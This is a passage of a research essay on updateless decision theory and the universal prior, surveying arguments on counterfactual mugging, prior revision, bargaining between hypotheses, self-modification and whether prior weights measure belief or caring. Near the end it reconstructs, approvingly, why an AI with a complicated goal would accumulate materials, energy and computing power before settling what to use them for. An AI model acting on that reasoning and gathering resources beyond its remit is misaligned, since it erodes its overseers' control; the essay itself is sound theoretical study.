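Dai imagined a game that the universal predictor would lose, in which a being with uncomputable powers always makes the next bit the opposite of the predictor's guess. The predictor is then wrong every time, while someone who always says "0" is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky replied that counting right and wrong guesses is the wrong measure. He expected the predictor's probabilities to approach 50 per cent, so that its logarithmic score would fall only a finite amount behind that of a rival that treated the bits as fair coin tosses.

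Dai's next example is harder to answer and needs no adversary. In each round, a player can take a guaranteed payoff of 2^(-100) or bet on a prize of 1 that comes up only in rare rounds. The gaps between these rounds are successive busy beaver numbers, which grow faster than any computable function. A person who understands the game knows that the prize rounds soon become impossible to guess, and takes the small payoff every time. The universal predictor keeps giving the prize a probability above 2^(-100) in rounds that have a short description, such as the round at twice the last gap. An agent that bets on those probabilities gives up the small payoff each time, and over an endless game its losses grow without limit. The person can't compute the probabilities but can prove which strategy is better. So an agent's predictions may be within 1,000 bits of every computable rival's while its winnings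 fall further and further behind those of one of them.

Yudkowsky's defence also applies less directly to UDT than to a predictor. Suppose a box reports, for one program after another, whether the program ever halts. No computer can do this for all programs, but a universal predictor would still predict the box very well. The first million answers all follow from one 20-bit number, the number of those million programs that halt. If we run them all side by side until that many have stopped, we know the rest never will. A short program with this number built in can therefore print all million answers, so the predictor's total loss over them is at most a few dozen bits plus a constant. That is a success for a predictor, but an updateless agent with universal weights on world programs gives no weight to a world that contains a genuine box of this kind, because no program generates one. It would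 instead choose its actions for their effects in worlds that imitate the box for a while.

In a LessWrong discussion of UDT, one reader rejected the restriction to computable worlds and the universal prior as wrong for most preferences, human preferences in particular. Another reader offered Yudkowsky's defence and called it completely correct, but was unsure how it fitted with UDT. The first reader asked why anyone should care about predicting better than others, especially if the universe is uncomputable and the predictions have nothing to do with that universe. I think the first reader has the stronger argument as far as UDT is concerned.

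 The weights in UDT multiply utilities, and a good record at prediction doesn't show that they multiply the right ones.

Dai raised a related worry in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010). Philosophers and mathematicians developed the universal prior and later suspected that it was wrong or incomplete. Dai argued that an expected-utility maximiser with the prior built in could never suspect this, or see that Bayesian updating is sometimes a mistake. UDT fixes the problem with updating but makes the problem with the prior harder to escape. An updateless agent uses its original prior to judge every policy, including the policy of replacing that prior, so it expects to gain nothing from a better one. A narrower fixed prior would be open to the same objection and would leave out more worlds. Dai's argument therefore counts against permanently fixing any prior, and doesn't support choosing a narrow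 one.

### What a working builder can have

No agent that runs on a computer can have the full breadth of the universal prior. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit with a probability of one half or less. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Every computable predictor therefore fails to learn some computable pattern.

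If human brains do nothing that a computer couldn't, then every engineer who has built a bridge did so with limited inductive assumptions, and a universal prior isn't strictly necessary for building things. A defender can say that engineers approximate the universal prior. Sterkenburg answers that any computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive, and that one can describe any computable method as an approximation by choosing a suitable reference machine. He thinks the advice to approximate the ideal means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

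That advice still has some force for an updateless agent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that many standard learning methods take both data and a model that the user chooses for the task. An engineer can use one model for concrete and another for soil, and can drop either model if it fails. An agent that fixes its weights once has to include all these models from the start. But by the bound above, an agent that spreads its weight equally over a thousand models loses at most 10 bits to the best of them. Such a prior would be enough for the structure with 20 parts and for the alternating valve, without covering every computable world.

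### Competent agents contain a model of their world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't become good at many long tasks without a model of its environment. This may look like a proof of Christiano's claim. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that doesn't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions available.

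The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can question the policy can then work out each transition probability with an error of at most

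√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for a transition with probability 0.5, and 0.005 for one with probability 0.999.

To estimate the probability P that a part works, one can offer the agent a choice of two goals for the next m trials: start with one action and have the part work at most k times, or start with another action and have it work more than k times. A competent agent will usually pursue the more likely goal, so its first action reveals which one that is. As k is raised step by step, the agent will switch near k = mP, and dividing the value of k at the switch by m gives an estimate of P.

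Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if it pursues only goals for the next step. Its policy can be optimal without containing any information about the probabilities. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they observe only in part. For randomising agents, his proof requires δ below one half. He also showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

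An updateless agent's policy also maps histories to actions, so the theorem would apply if we could give the agent different goals and it did well at them. Its policy would then contain an accurate model of its surroundings, even though its weights had never changed.

But the theorem requires a model and doesn't constrain the prior that led to it. A programmer could copy the 2,000 transition probabilities of the experimental environment into an agent, which would then have a perfect model without learning anything. An agent that had to learn them could count how often each transition occurs and apply a version of Laplace's rule. Counting works there because Richens and colleagues assume that the probabilities never change. Whether the agent should expect that kind of stability is at issue in Christiano's question.

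## Do the prior's learning guarantees hold for an agent that never updates?

Solomonoff's theorem limits the harm from a predictor's bad starting weights because the predictor conditions on what it sees. Suppose the real world, A, has a weight of 2^(-100) and a rival hypothesis, B, has a weight of 2^(-90), so B initially counts 1,024 times as much. If A's program predicts every observed bit with certainty and B gives each one a probability of one half, each bit halves B's weight relative to A's. The two weights are equal after 10 bits, and after 30 bits A's is about a million times larger. Over its whole life, the predictor loses only about 10 bits of logarithmic score because of B's larger starting weight.

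An updateless agent with the same weights may never overcome that head start if what happens in B depends on what the agent does in A.

### A wrong weight that evidence doesn't correct

Let B now be a world that the agent's observations in A rule out completely, and suppose that B contains a predictor of the agent's behaviour in A. If the agent would give up 100 units of utility in A, the predictor creates 1 unit in B. Giving up the 100 units changes the policy's score by

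−100 · 2^(-100) + 1 · 2^(-90) = 924 · 2^(-100).

The change is positive, so the agent in A should give up 100 units to create one unit in a world it knows it isn't in. It would accept any loss below 1,024 units. An updating agent would have set B's weight to zero and kept the 100 units.

Seeing more of A doesn't help, because A's weight is still 2^(-100) after a billion observations. The agent's losses depend on how many of its choices the predictor looks at. The agent can go on losing 100 units a day if the predictor looks at all of them, but if it looks at only one, the agent can follow the evidence in the rest. B could have the shorter program even though it contains a prediction about A, because a short program can work through all possible programs in turn, including A's, without containing a separate description of any of them.

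Without the predictor, B adds the same amount to the score of every option in A, as in the urn case. B therefore doesn't affect how the options compare, and both kinds of agent choose the same action. The learning guarantees then carry over, and B's head start harms the updateless agent no more than the updating one.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) states a similar condition and illustrates it with a modified counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has an unknown bias, with all values equally likely, and the agent first sees some demonstration flips. In one version, Omega asks what the agent would have done after the flips it actually saw. If heads has probability p given those flips, agreeing to pay is worth 100(1 − p) − 10p, which is positive when p is below 10/11. By Laplace's rule,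 p is exactly 10/11 after nine heads in a row, so the agent refuses after ten.

In the other version, Omega pays out on tails with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over every sequence of flips it might have seen. Now the agent pays even after a thousand heads. If a sequence has prior probability q, agreeing to pay after it raises the score by 50q through the tails branch and lowers it by at most 10q. The prior and the evidence are the same in both versions, but the agent responds to the evidence only in the version where Omega also does.

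### Do the strange worlds cancel out?

A universal prior gives some weight to every computable world, including a great many that contain predictors. One LessWrong contributor used No-mega, a being that rewards people who would have refused Omega, to argue that a UDT agent might not pay a counterfactual mugger. Before the agent has heard of either being, it has no obvious reason to think Omega is more likely. If it gives them equal weight, refusing is the better policy, because No-mega needs only about a third of their combined weight for refusing to win. UDT doesn't let the agent discard No-mega after meeting Omega, just as it doesn't let the agent discard the heads branch after seeing tails.

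One person who replied largely agreed, calling UDT "hugely sensitive to the prior", far more so than causal or evidential decision theory. They added that learning properties such as those of the Solomonoff prior become "much less helpful". They still thought it useful to study one puzzle at a time, as long as people remember that other parts of a real agent's prior may interfere.

Another reader thought that the same kind of argument could support any answer to any puzzle, since someone could equally well invent a being that rewards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma or one that rewards defection. This reader expected the incentives from all such beings to conflict and almost certainly cancel out.

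With a universal prior, muggers and anti-muggers may not cancel out. In the online discussion *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, one participant wrote that real agents presumably use a broad prior like the universal one, and that they should pay because muggers are likelier than anti-muggers. One reason to think muggers are likelier, given by a LessWrong commenter, is that No-mega's description has to mention Omega. That makes it longer, perhaps by 100 bits, in which case No-mega's weight is smaller by a factor of 2^100.

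Paying wins even if No-mega's program is only two bits longer than Omega's, since refusing then earns 2,500 for every 4,950 that paying earns. One extra bit isn't quite enough (5,000 against 4,950), and a change of reference machine can shift program lengths by much more than two bits. No-mega's reward could also be larger, and multiplying a payment by 2^100 adds far fewer than 100 bits to a program. So if the agent's utility has no upper limit, the extra length of No-mega's program may not make paying the better policy. The person who started the discussion concluded that nobody knows enough to say which policy UDT would choose for a given prior, and for that reason doubted that the theory was useful.

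In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Abram Demski (2024) gives an example in which the strange worlds don't cancel out. An agent's prior assigns probability one half to Lizard World, where the inhabitants richly reward any agent whose policy matches an updating agent's. If the reward is large enough, a UDT agent on Earth will refuse every counterfactual mugging, even though it can see that it is on Earth. The puzzles that make UDT look good rest on the assumption that the prior contains no such world. Demski finds this implausible for a prior as broad as Solomonoff's, but an agent needs a broad prior to learn.

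One reader objected that updating agents have the same trouble, since their priors may include a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. The author replied that UDT faces both that problem and the lizards, and that the lizards are harder to deal with. When another reader brought up worlds that penalise what the lizards reward, he admitted that he had overstated the case, but he still doubted that the rewards and penalties would all cancel.

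### Paying for ever

Demski's essay begins with a milder case, in which Omega returns every week with the same offer about the same coin. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks for $100 each week. If it had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Choosing between always paying and never paying has the same structure as a single mugging, so a UDT agent pays forever. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many readers would feel foolish for giving up so much for a heads world that never existed.

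For readers who would still pay, he replaces the coin with a digit in the binary expansion of π. The agent doesn't know the digit when Omega first asks, but the digit could never have been different. Universal weights on world programs don't help, because the digit is the same in every world a program can generate. An agent that wants to stay updateless about the digit needs separate starting weights for mathematical claims, and Solomonoff's theorem guarantees nothing about those.

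Demski considers a rule he calls Eventual Learning. Let P_0 be the agent's prior and P_n the beliefs it would have after updating on everything up to time n. At time t, the agent follows the policy that is best by P_f(t), where f(t) may lag behind t but must grow without limit. Under this rule, commitments last for a while and then lapse. For example, if f(t) is t/2 and the agent learns at time 10 how the coin fell, then from time 20 onwards the beliefs it acts on include the result, so it stops paying. If Omega instead tosses a new coin each time, the agent at time 100 acts on its beliefs from time 50. Those beliefs treat the new coin as fair and include what the agent had learned by then about Omega's honesty, so it pays.

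The alternative is to keep UDT as it is and restrict the prior. Demski would like a prior such that, for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are also best according to P_n. Nobody knows whether such a prior could be rich enough to learn about situations like counterfactual muggings. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that people who apply UDT to a puzzle already assume the agent has learned which puzzle it faces. He doesn't insist on it as a requirement of rationality.

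In his essay, Demski imagines a critic who objects that UDT departs from the best action in its own branch only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning tells the agent to ignore that reason. Demski replies that a reason supplied by the prior is good only if the prior is good. Suppose designers want an AI to use the human prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates. They can't tell which is right, but the AI could find out. If a policy based on a 50-50 mixture would be catastrophic by the standards of the right candidate, the designers will want the AI to learn which one is right and drop the other. He thinks people are in the same position with their own priors, and should revise them as they learn more about which prior is correct.

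This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to build a universal prior into an AI. It is weaker against someone who is certain that the universal prior is correct, because that person has nothing left to learn about which prior is correct.

### Revising the prior

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) presents an earlier version of the idea, for agents that have failed to think of some possibilities. When such an agent thinks of a new possibility, it can't condition on it, because its prior doesn't include it. Instead, the agent forms a new prior, the one it now believes it should have had at the start. It then follows the policy that is best by this new prior among those consistent with its past actions, even if that means dropping its earlier plans.

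They illustrate this with a game of Chicken, in which each of two drivers can dare or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor that foresees her policy and moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and it swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves when it foresees that she will dare whatever happens, so she commits to daring. The predictor dares anyway, and Alice first considers that it may be crazy and dare against everyone. If she now thinks she should have given this possibility probability c, then always daring had an expected value of −10c from the start, and swerving when the predictor dares had an expected value of −1. She abandons her commitment if c is above 1/10.

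A normal predictor can exploit this by daring on purpose, to make Alice consider the possibility of a crazy predictor. She then swerves and loses 1, where a stubborn Alice would have lost nothing. But if c is 1/2, the stubborn policy loses Alice 5 on average. Macé and colleagues also define a version that keeps the old commitment whenever dropping it would let someone exploit the agent, but they prefer to accept some exploitation. A critic objected that an agent gives up value whenever it revokes a commitment. Macé and colleagues replied that it gives up no expected value under the prior it should have had.

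They also want agents to be able to revise their priors after philosophical reflection, for instance if they discover a better principle for setting them, but they leave the details to later work. For an agent with the full universal prior, this is the more important kind of revision. Its prior already covers every computable world, so it can't think of one that was left out, but it might still conclude that it had used the wrong reference machine or that uncomputable worlds deserve some weight.

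An agent that rewrites its prior must choose the new weights. A popular proposal is to keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Steele and Stefansson (2021), in *Belief revision for growing awareness*, use counterexamples to argue that rationality doesn't always require this. Revision can also damage learning in agents that do update. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that one method for adding new statistical hypotheses during Bayesian learning loses the classical guarantee that the learner's predictions will merge with those of the true hypothesis. They designed a modified method that keeps a version of the guarantee.

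### Bargaining between hypotheses

An agent could limit how much it pays in total instead of letting a commitment lapse after a certain time. Demski gives a rough calculation in which the two branches of the coin flip bargain with each other. The agent starts with $500, and Omega will ask it for $100 five times. John Nash's standard solution to bargaining problems maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which here is the product of their final wealth.

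| Times the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas ordinary UDT would maximise the average and pay all five times, leaving nothing in the tails branch. The calculation gives no reason to include the tails branch in the bargain, since that branch only loses money. Demski imagines the payments as part of some larger deal between hypotheses.

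Demski turned this into a definite rule in *Geometric UDT* (2025). In his example, an AI gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that humans value rainbows and that they value puppies, and will find out within seconds which is true. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis's values apply only to the world in which it is true, finding out first scores 95 and "always rainbows" scores 50, so a UDT agent learns. If they apply equally to both worlds, finding out first still scores 95 but "always rainbows" scores 100, so the agent makes rainbows even after seeing that humans value puppies.

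Geometric UDT starts from how well the agent would do under each hypothesis if it simply updated, and looks for a policy that maximizes the product of the gains over that baseline. In the rainbow example, no policy improves on the baseline under both hypotheses, because more of one thing means less of the other, so the agent finds out what humans value and acts on it. A reader objected that if both worlds matter equally under both hypotheses, the agent should make rainbows, which are easier to make. Demski replied that this would be right if the 50-50 split described what people want. If it describes their uncertainty about which of the two they want, "always rainbows" has an even chance of being a catastrophe.

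The rule stops working when whatever is good under one hypothesis is equally bad under another, because nothing can then bring gains under both, and the product of gains is never above zero. Demski points out that a broad enough set of hypotheses will contain an opposite for every member. An agent with such a prior does no better by following the rule than by updating, so it loses the advantages of being updateless.

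### Is there a neutral rule for what to learn?

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these problems, doubts that anyone can find a general solution. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he describes a trade-off for every piece of information. If an agent lets its actions depend on the information, it can respond better to its circumstances. But it may lose the benefits of coordinating with its counterfactual selves, and other agents may exploit the dependence. The agent has to decide which dependences to allow before it knows their consequences. Different priors lead to different choices, and Soto sees no rule for choosing that is independent of the agent's beliefs.

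Soto argues that if an agent learns everything and only then decides what to use, either that decision depends on what it has learned, and the loss of coordination returns in the decision itself, or it doesn't, and the agent is just following its prior. Soto and Demski's formal model of an updateless agent that learns mathematics leaves exactly what to update on as a free parameter.

Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness doesn't mean refusing to learn. An updateless agent reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never has to avoid learning something. Soto agreed, but worried that the past self may have been wrong about which reactions to want, and that two updateless agents with different priors may fail to coordinate.

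Another commenter suggested distinguishing observation from computation, so that the agent stays updateless about what it observes but learns freely from what it computes. Such an agent would stop paying once it had computed the digit of π. Soto replied that the distinction isn't sharp, and that other agents might gain by ignoring it. A defender of the open-minded approach argued that an agent following it won't revise its policy if it knows of a specific reason why doing so would be harmful. If it knows of none, assuming that there is one would be arbitrary. This is sensible, but it still relies on the agent's own view of which dangers are likely, as we would expect from Soto's argument.

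If every updateless agent used the universal prior with the same reference machine, they would at least agree on which dependences to allow. This is a reason to share a prior, but any other shared prior would work as well.

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Cole Wyeth goes further than Soto. He argues that updatelessness massively amplifies any fault in the prior, so an agent may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. He would be interested in a prior designed to make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is well informed. He also suggests an agent that uses evidential decision theory to choose a policy based on everything it knows at the time, then commits to it. He admits that if such an agent can modify itself freely from the moment it is created, it may commit while it still knows almost nothing.

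A more hopeful approach assumes that the world contains few dangerous links. Soto reports unpublished work by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, in which updateless policies do well in the long run as long as there isn't too much information that would be harmful to learn. Demski compares this kind of assumption to one that theorists already make about ordinary learning agents, that the environment contains no fatal traps. A universal prior doesn't automatically satisfy the assumption of few dangerous links, because it gives positive weight to worlds with links of every computable kind.

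### Would an updateless agent keep its own design?

Defenders of never updating often point out that an updating agent has reason to rewrite itself into one that doesn't update. The argument would be stronger if an updateless agent had no reason to rewrite itself, but in 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing this. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, offers three such theorems as mathematical sketches.

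The simplest result concerns UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another in which the agent only pretends to modify itself, in a way that outsiders can't detect, and from then on acts as the modified agent would have. An assumption called Policy Fairness requires the agent's prior to give two policies the same expected utility if their outward behaviour is the same in this sense. Every self-modifying policy then has an equally good alternative without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

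| Agent | What the theorem assumes |
|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 | Policy Fairness |
| UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time | Policy Fairness, and that if a whole policy looks at least as good as the agent's own, so does each of its actions |
| UDT 1.0, under more realistic reasoning about itself | A finer-grained version of fairness; self-modifications that change only one response each; certainty that it will follow UDT 1.0; certainty that its separate choices will fit together; and confidence in the results of its own future maximising |

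Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with the result for UDT 1.1, because one calculation determines all of the agent's choices and the agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee. The second theorem's added assumption nearly presupposes that the agent trusts itself. The third theorem avoids this, but the agent has to know how valuable its future choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

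None of the theorems requires the prior to be accurate. Suppose the agent that gives up 100 units in A for 1 unit in B runs UDT 1.1 and has a prior that satisfies Policy Fairness. It has no reason to change its design either, and it will keep making that trade. It is also doubtful that a universal prior satisfies Policy Fairness exactly, because some short programs generate worlds that reward or punish self-modification itself, and nobody has shown that these rewards and punishments cancel out.

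Demski and colleagues call the starting beliefs about mathematics of an agent with limited computing power "terrible", because the agent forms them before it has had time to think. They want such an agent to act as if it had updated on its later calculations unless it has a good reason not to, just as the agent that saw the demonstration flips followed the evidence when Omega followed it too. They don't yet know how to do this, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when the agent has only thought for longer.

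## Is the prior a belief or part of what the agent wants, and what if its goal is complicated?

An updateless agent uses its starting weights only to multiply utilities. Suppose it must choose between a policy that succeeds only in world 1 and one that succeeds only in world 2. It gives each world a weight of 0.5, and it values success at 10 in world 1 and at 1 in world 2. The first policy scores 5 and the second scores 0.5. Another agent gives the worlds weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values success at 5.56 and 5. Its scores are about 5 and 0.5, so it makes the same choice. The first agent seems to have no idea which world it is in and to care mainly about world 1. The second seems fairly sure that it is in world 1 and to care about the two almost equally. An observer could not tell from either agent's behavior which description is right.

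The same exchange works for any number of worlds. If we replace the weights w1, w2, … with other positive weights v1, v2, … and multiply each world's utility by its w/v, every policy keeps its score. A weight of zero is an exception, because no utility can make up for it. Infinitely many worlds can also cause trouble, because the factors w/v may grow without limit.

Ordinary decision theory faces this ambiguity too, and usually escapes it by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every world. A person's betting odds then reveal their probabilities. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, looks for a prize that satisfies this assumption. Money doesn't, because ten dollars paid out during hyperinflation buys very little. Pieces of chocolate seem better, until he tries them on Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which researchers toss a fair coin and wake a sleeper once if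 it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory after each waking. At each waking she can have chocolate if the coin landed heads, or chocolate if a random number between 0 and 1 is below p. Her probability of heads is the p at which she doesn't mind which offer she takes. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, p is 1/3. If the second adds nothing, she compares a chance of 1/2 with

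p/2 + (1 − (1 − p)²)/2,

and p is about 0.382. Her probability depends on what she thinks a repeated experience is worth.

The best prize Matolcsi finds for a bet is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. But if the bet is about whether we live in a simulation, it isn't clear whether the planet should appear inside or outside the simulation. He keeps probabilities for everyday questions, such as whether it will rain, but for stranger ones he asks which action is at issue. A universal prior belongs with the stranger questions, because it assigns probabilities to all possible worlds.

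### Weights as a measure of caring

Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) lists four things that weights on possible worlds could measure, all of which he had considered or held at some point.

| What the weights measure | Dai's difficulty with it |
|---|---|
| Belief about which single world is real | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and we know nothing about how that came about |
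| Belief about which of many real worlds one is in | Before observing anything, one has no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| How real each world is | It seems arbitrary that some worlds are more real, and we know nothing about what makes them so |
| How much one cares about each world | This is arbitrary too, but preferences are allowed to be |

The starting weights are supposed to express total ignorance, but Dai doubts that any weights can. Anyone looking at a universal prior could work out which reference machine it uses, and Dai asks where that information came from. One possible answer is that evolution has built useful information into our genes. Dai replies that we can trust such a prior only if evolution worked roughly like Bayesian updating, and then we would have to explain evolution's own prior. He leans towards reading the weights as how much the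 agent cares about each possible world, because arbitrary weights are least of a problem on that reading.

Treating the prior as a measure of caring also suits UDT. An agent that pays the counterfactual mugger knows that the coin landed tails, so it seems to be ignoring what it knows if its weights are beliefs. But if the weights measure how much it cares about each world, the agent pays because it cares about what happens in the heads world, and learning that it isn't in that world gives it no reason to stop caring about it.

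The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has defended a version in which no possible world is more real than another and he cares about each in proportion to its simplicity. In the discussion of Benya's *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014), he denied that this discriminates against people in complicated worlds. He treats each world as an infinite string of bits that begins with a program, and he cares about all strings equally. A particular 500-bit program begins 1,024 times as many strings, by measure, as a particular 510-bit one, so equal concern for strings produces the universal weights. The argument depends on choosing strings as the things to treat equally, and Garrabrant says only that this choice feels uniform to him.

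### Could an agent care about whatever it likes?

A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* objected that, if the weights are a matter of taste, people might as well adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, which favours worlds where everything turns out as they want. The reader also saw no reason to favour simple worlds over ones where people succeed in proportion to how much of their skin is covered in red paint. A defender of the caring reading asked what the reader would do if a watertight argument showed that all possible worlds are real. The defender argued that someone who still wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets already cares more about simple worlds. The reader agreed that this was a good point.

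An updateless agent would also gain little from wishful thinking, because a world that goes well whatever the agent does has no effect on which policy the agent chooses.

In the LessWrong discussion *terminal and instrumental beliefs*, one participant raised a similar objection by imagining someone who cares only about universes in which God exists. Such a person acts exactly as if God's existence were certain, and the participant asked what this could mean in a universe without God. Many people will find it hard to accept that, on the caring reading, this person isn't mistaken about anything, because the weights don't describe the universe.

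In the comments on Benya's post, kokotajlod made the most general complaint, that any theory with awkward predictions can survive if its supporters adjust their values to compensate. Suppose the universe is so large that every physically possible thing happens somewhere. Someone who believes that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter could then say that they care most about the copies of themselves whose solar systems contain such a teapot. Garrabrant admitted that there is no objective difference in principle between this and his own position. He compared his position to his view that killing really is bad, although he knows no argument for that view that would satisfy everyone.

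Kokotajlod then imagined a society whose members disagree about which simplicity prior to use, and a huge particle collider whose results the rival priors predict differently. If a prior measures how much someone cares about each possible world, this is a disagreement about ethics. People whose prior favoured the wrong result can say that they live in a more complicated world than the ones they care about most, and no experiment will change their minds.

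If the prior's weights express how much an agent cares about each world, they don't need to be justified. But this also leaves anyone who wants to recommend the universal prior with no way to justify its weights, which is a serious problem. A good record at prediction doesn't give anyone a reason to care less about a world because its program is 10 bits longer.

Benya's own doubt concerns a world that is orderly except for one event, in which everyone on Earth hears a bell and then a voice announcing that all mathematically possible worlds exist. If the announcement adds 300 bits to the program that generates this world, the world is 2^300 times less important under the universal prior than the same world without the announcement. Benya still considers such a world "pretty simple". Someone can therefore like simplicity in the everyday sense without caring about worlds in proportion to their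 weight under the universal prior.

Dai commented on the same post that he would be wary of saying that we do or should care more about simple worlds. A human brain contains a finite amount of information, so a person can't distribute their concern too differently from a universal prior. If a person's real weighting takes 1,000 bits to describe, the universal prior gives every world at least about 2^(-1000) times as much weight as that person does. Dai thought that this might make an agent with universal weights look reasonable to us despite having the wrong values. He thought we would first need to understand what it means for a person to have certain values in order to make progress.

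### Caring about other things and acting for simple worlds

Matolcsi also rejects Garrabrant's weighting. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), he estimates that mathematical simplicity accounts for about 0.1 per cent of what he cares about. Weighting universes by simplicity appeals to him roughly as much as ranking them by how dramatic they are and giving half the weight to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next and so on. He thinks people who start from simplicity are cheating a little, because it appeals to them only after they have seen physics succeed. He would instead divide his concern among many such weightings and limit how much each can contribute to the total.

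Even so, he ends up acting almost entirely for the sake of simple worlds. His surroundings seem to follow simple physical laws, and he sees no obvious reason why someone in such surroundings would have much influence over the most dramatic worlds. He gives a 0.1 per cent chance that a simple-looking world is the best place from which to serve any other weighting, then cuts this to a quarter because the idea is so contrived. The other weightings therefore count for about 0.025 per cent against 0.1 per cent for simplicity, which is a fifth of the total. Their share falls to about 1 per cent once he accounts for living at an unusually important time by the standards of simple worlds and having very little idea how to help other worlds.

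He says the numbers are more or less made up. The reasoning still matters for UDT, because the action a policy prescribes after orderly observations affects its score only in worlds that depend on what the agent does after seeing them. So an agent might give simple worlds very little prior weight and still act much like one with a universal prior when its surroundings are orderly.

A third position is to use no weights. *PSA* (2026), a LessWrong post about how to weigh all possible realities, finds the caring reading unmotivated because probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on preferences. It suggests adding up everything that matters across all worlds, using a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. But such sums can depend on the order of the terms. The author suspects that the only principled order might come from a universal Turing machine, which would bring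 back some form of simplicity prior and the problem of choosing a machine.

### When the weights are hidden inside the goal

The case for the universal prior rests on the need to build infrastructure. Christiano didn't explain why this case becomes unclear "when U is complicated". The caring reading suggests an explanation, but what follows is a reconstruction, not Christiano's own argument.

In a simple case, the agent's goal is to maximise 0.5·u1(E1) + 0.5·u2(E2), where E1 and E2 are the runs of two world programs specified in full in the goal. The weights are part of the goal, so the agent doesn't need to assume anything about which worlds count. If the goal used 2^(-n) in place of 0.5, the universal weights would be correct by definition.

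In Christiano's proposal, the community of emulated people might consider many possible worlds, judge how well the AI acted in each, and output a weighted sum of the results as U. The AI should then use the weights the community would settle on. The definition of U fixes these weights, but the AI can't run the computation that would reveal them, so it can only assign credences to the weightings the community might adopt and use the average.

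Suppose the AI's observations so far fit two worlds, one simple and one complicated. The AI has credence 0.7 that U favours simple worlds, giving the simple world a weight of 0.9 and the complicated one 0.1, and credence 0.3 that these weights are reversed. Its average weights are 0.66 for the simple world and 0.34 for the complicated one. It can commit to a project that achieves 100 in one world and nothing in the other, or it can first gather resources and work out more about U, then choose the better project but achieve a tenth less.

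| Plan | Value if U favours simple worlds | Value if it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the simple world | 90 | 10 | 66 |
| Commit to the complicated world | 10 | 90 | 34 |
| Gather resources, learn about U, then commit | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The third plan is best as long as the delay causes a loss of less than about 27 per cent. The plan depends on the AI being able to learn which hypothesis is true. If it can't, it will still eventually commit to the simple world, and the delay reduces 66 to about 59.

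Gathering resources requires infrastructure, and it can be worth building before the AI knows whether orderly worlds matter. The structure with 20 parts from earlier is worth 979 in a world where parts are reliable and −1 in a world where each works with probability one half. If U gives the unreliable world a weight of 0.9, building is still worth 0.1 × 979 − 0.9, or about 97. It breaks even when the reliable world has a weight of only 1 in 980. An agent can achieve very little in a world without regularities, so such a world has little effect on what it should build, unless building carries a large penalty there.

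On this reconstruction, an AI with a complicated U still has good reason to act as if its surroundings were orderly while it accumulates materials, energy and computing power. Its uncertainty matters more when it decides what to use them for. Christiano's two remarks are then compatible, because the AI needs something like an inductive prior to accumulate resources, but it isn't clear that the same prior is right for deciding how to use them.

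Matolcsi reaches a similar conclusion about his own life. He doesn't know how much he ultimately cares about different worlds, and he hopes to settle this during a long period of reflection with good advisers. Until then, he mostly tries to give more options to his future self and to people with similar values.

### Asking the emulated human

If the right weights depend on what the emulated people would conclude, the AI could try to defer to those people. The reader who suggested asking the emulated human for the right distribution doubted that such an AI would work immediately, but thought some kind of bootstrapping scheme might be possible.

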